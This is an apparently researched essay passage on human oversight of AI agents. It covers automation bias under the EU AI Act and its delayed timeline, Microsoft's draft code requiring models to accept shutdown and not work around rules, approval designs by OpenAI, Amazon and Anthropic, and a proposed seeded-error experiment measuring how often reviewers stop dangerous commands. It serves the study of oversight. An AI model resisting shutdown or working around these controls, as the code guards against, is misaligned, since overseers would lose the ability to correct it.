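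*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, although the deployer, the organization that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload and fatigue. A separate article requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight. Neither duty requires anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will meet their duty just by adding a notice. A notice would probably do little, since the developers in one survey who knew about agents' risks approved actions less carefully than the others.

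The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad approval does not prove automation bias, and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. Seeded errors would partly solve this, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also warn that a system designed to encourage doubt can lead people to reject good output.

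Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. They were delayed partly because the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and only one standard, on quality management, had come out by that update. While the standards are unfinished, people who want the law to require measured detection rates still have an opportunity to pursue that.

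### What companies promise

AI companies use "human control" to mean different things. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft asked for feedback on the draft. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

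The draft governs how a model should behave when someone intervenes. Even with an obedient model, a company needs people who will notice a reason to intervene. Microsoft has told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

OpenAI designed Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, with three levels of control. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's cloud service for building agents lets developers choose whether the user simply confirms an action or takes back control and can change its details. Editing an action probably takes more attention than approving it.

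Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing approvals with an automatic check. Any factory using Dodge's plan would have a numerical threshold for increasing human checks, but neither Anthropic's August announcement nor Microsoft's preference for selective review comes with one.

### Repairing human review or replacing most of it

Mitchell and colleagues think that developers have built agents that wear out the people who oversee them, and that better design and working conditions can repair much of the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead handed most routine approvals to a second model, and Amazon's top security engineer shares their doubts about repeated human approval. Both sides accept that people approve too much without reading, but they disagree about whether the cause is working conditions or the limits of human attention.

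The strongest argument for replacing human review is volume. Nobody can read 20,000 actions a week carefully, and a policy that assumes they can will lead reviewers to approve actions without properly checking them. Even people who favor human oversight warn against expecting too much of it. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

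However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were working under roughly the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues want to change. They stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which shows how well people review ordinary permission prompts, but not how well they would do with fewer prompts, regular seeded errors and short shifts. The airport screeners had training, constant seeding and 20-minute limits, all of which such a repair might include, and they caught 79% of real items in covert tests. The comparison is loose, because a gun in a bag is a more familiar sight than a dangerous command, and airports select and certify their screeners for this task. But it suggests that organizations can get good detection from people if they are willing to pay for it.

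Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that developers often train models on human approval, which is a poor guide if tired people approve whatever sounds confident. Their reply is a good reason to keep measuring both people and models, but a weaker argument against automatic checks, which a company can test today. They also concede that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder, so if a company adds this friction, its programmers could switch to a tool without it.

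A fairly small experiment could settle part of the dispute. A company could randomly assign some programmers to ordinary prompts and others to a repaired version, in which they would review only the riskier actions, take regular breaks and get feedback on seeded errors. The company could then plant dangerous commands of a kind neither group had seen. About 100 programmers in each group would probably be enough to detect a rise from 14% to 30% in the share of these commands stopped. If the repaired group stopped no more than 30%, it would still be far behind the automatic check, and it would be hard to justify spending reviewers' time on routine prompts.
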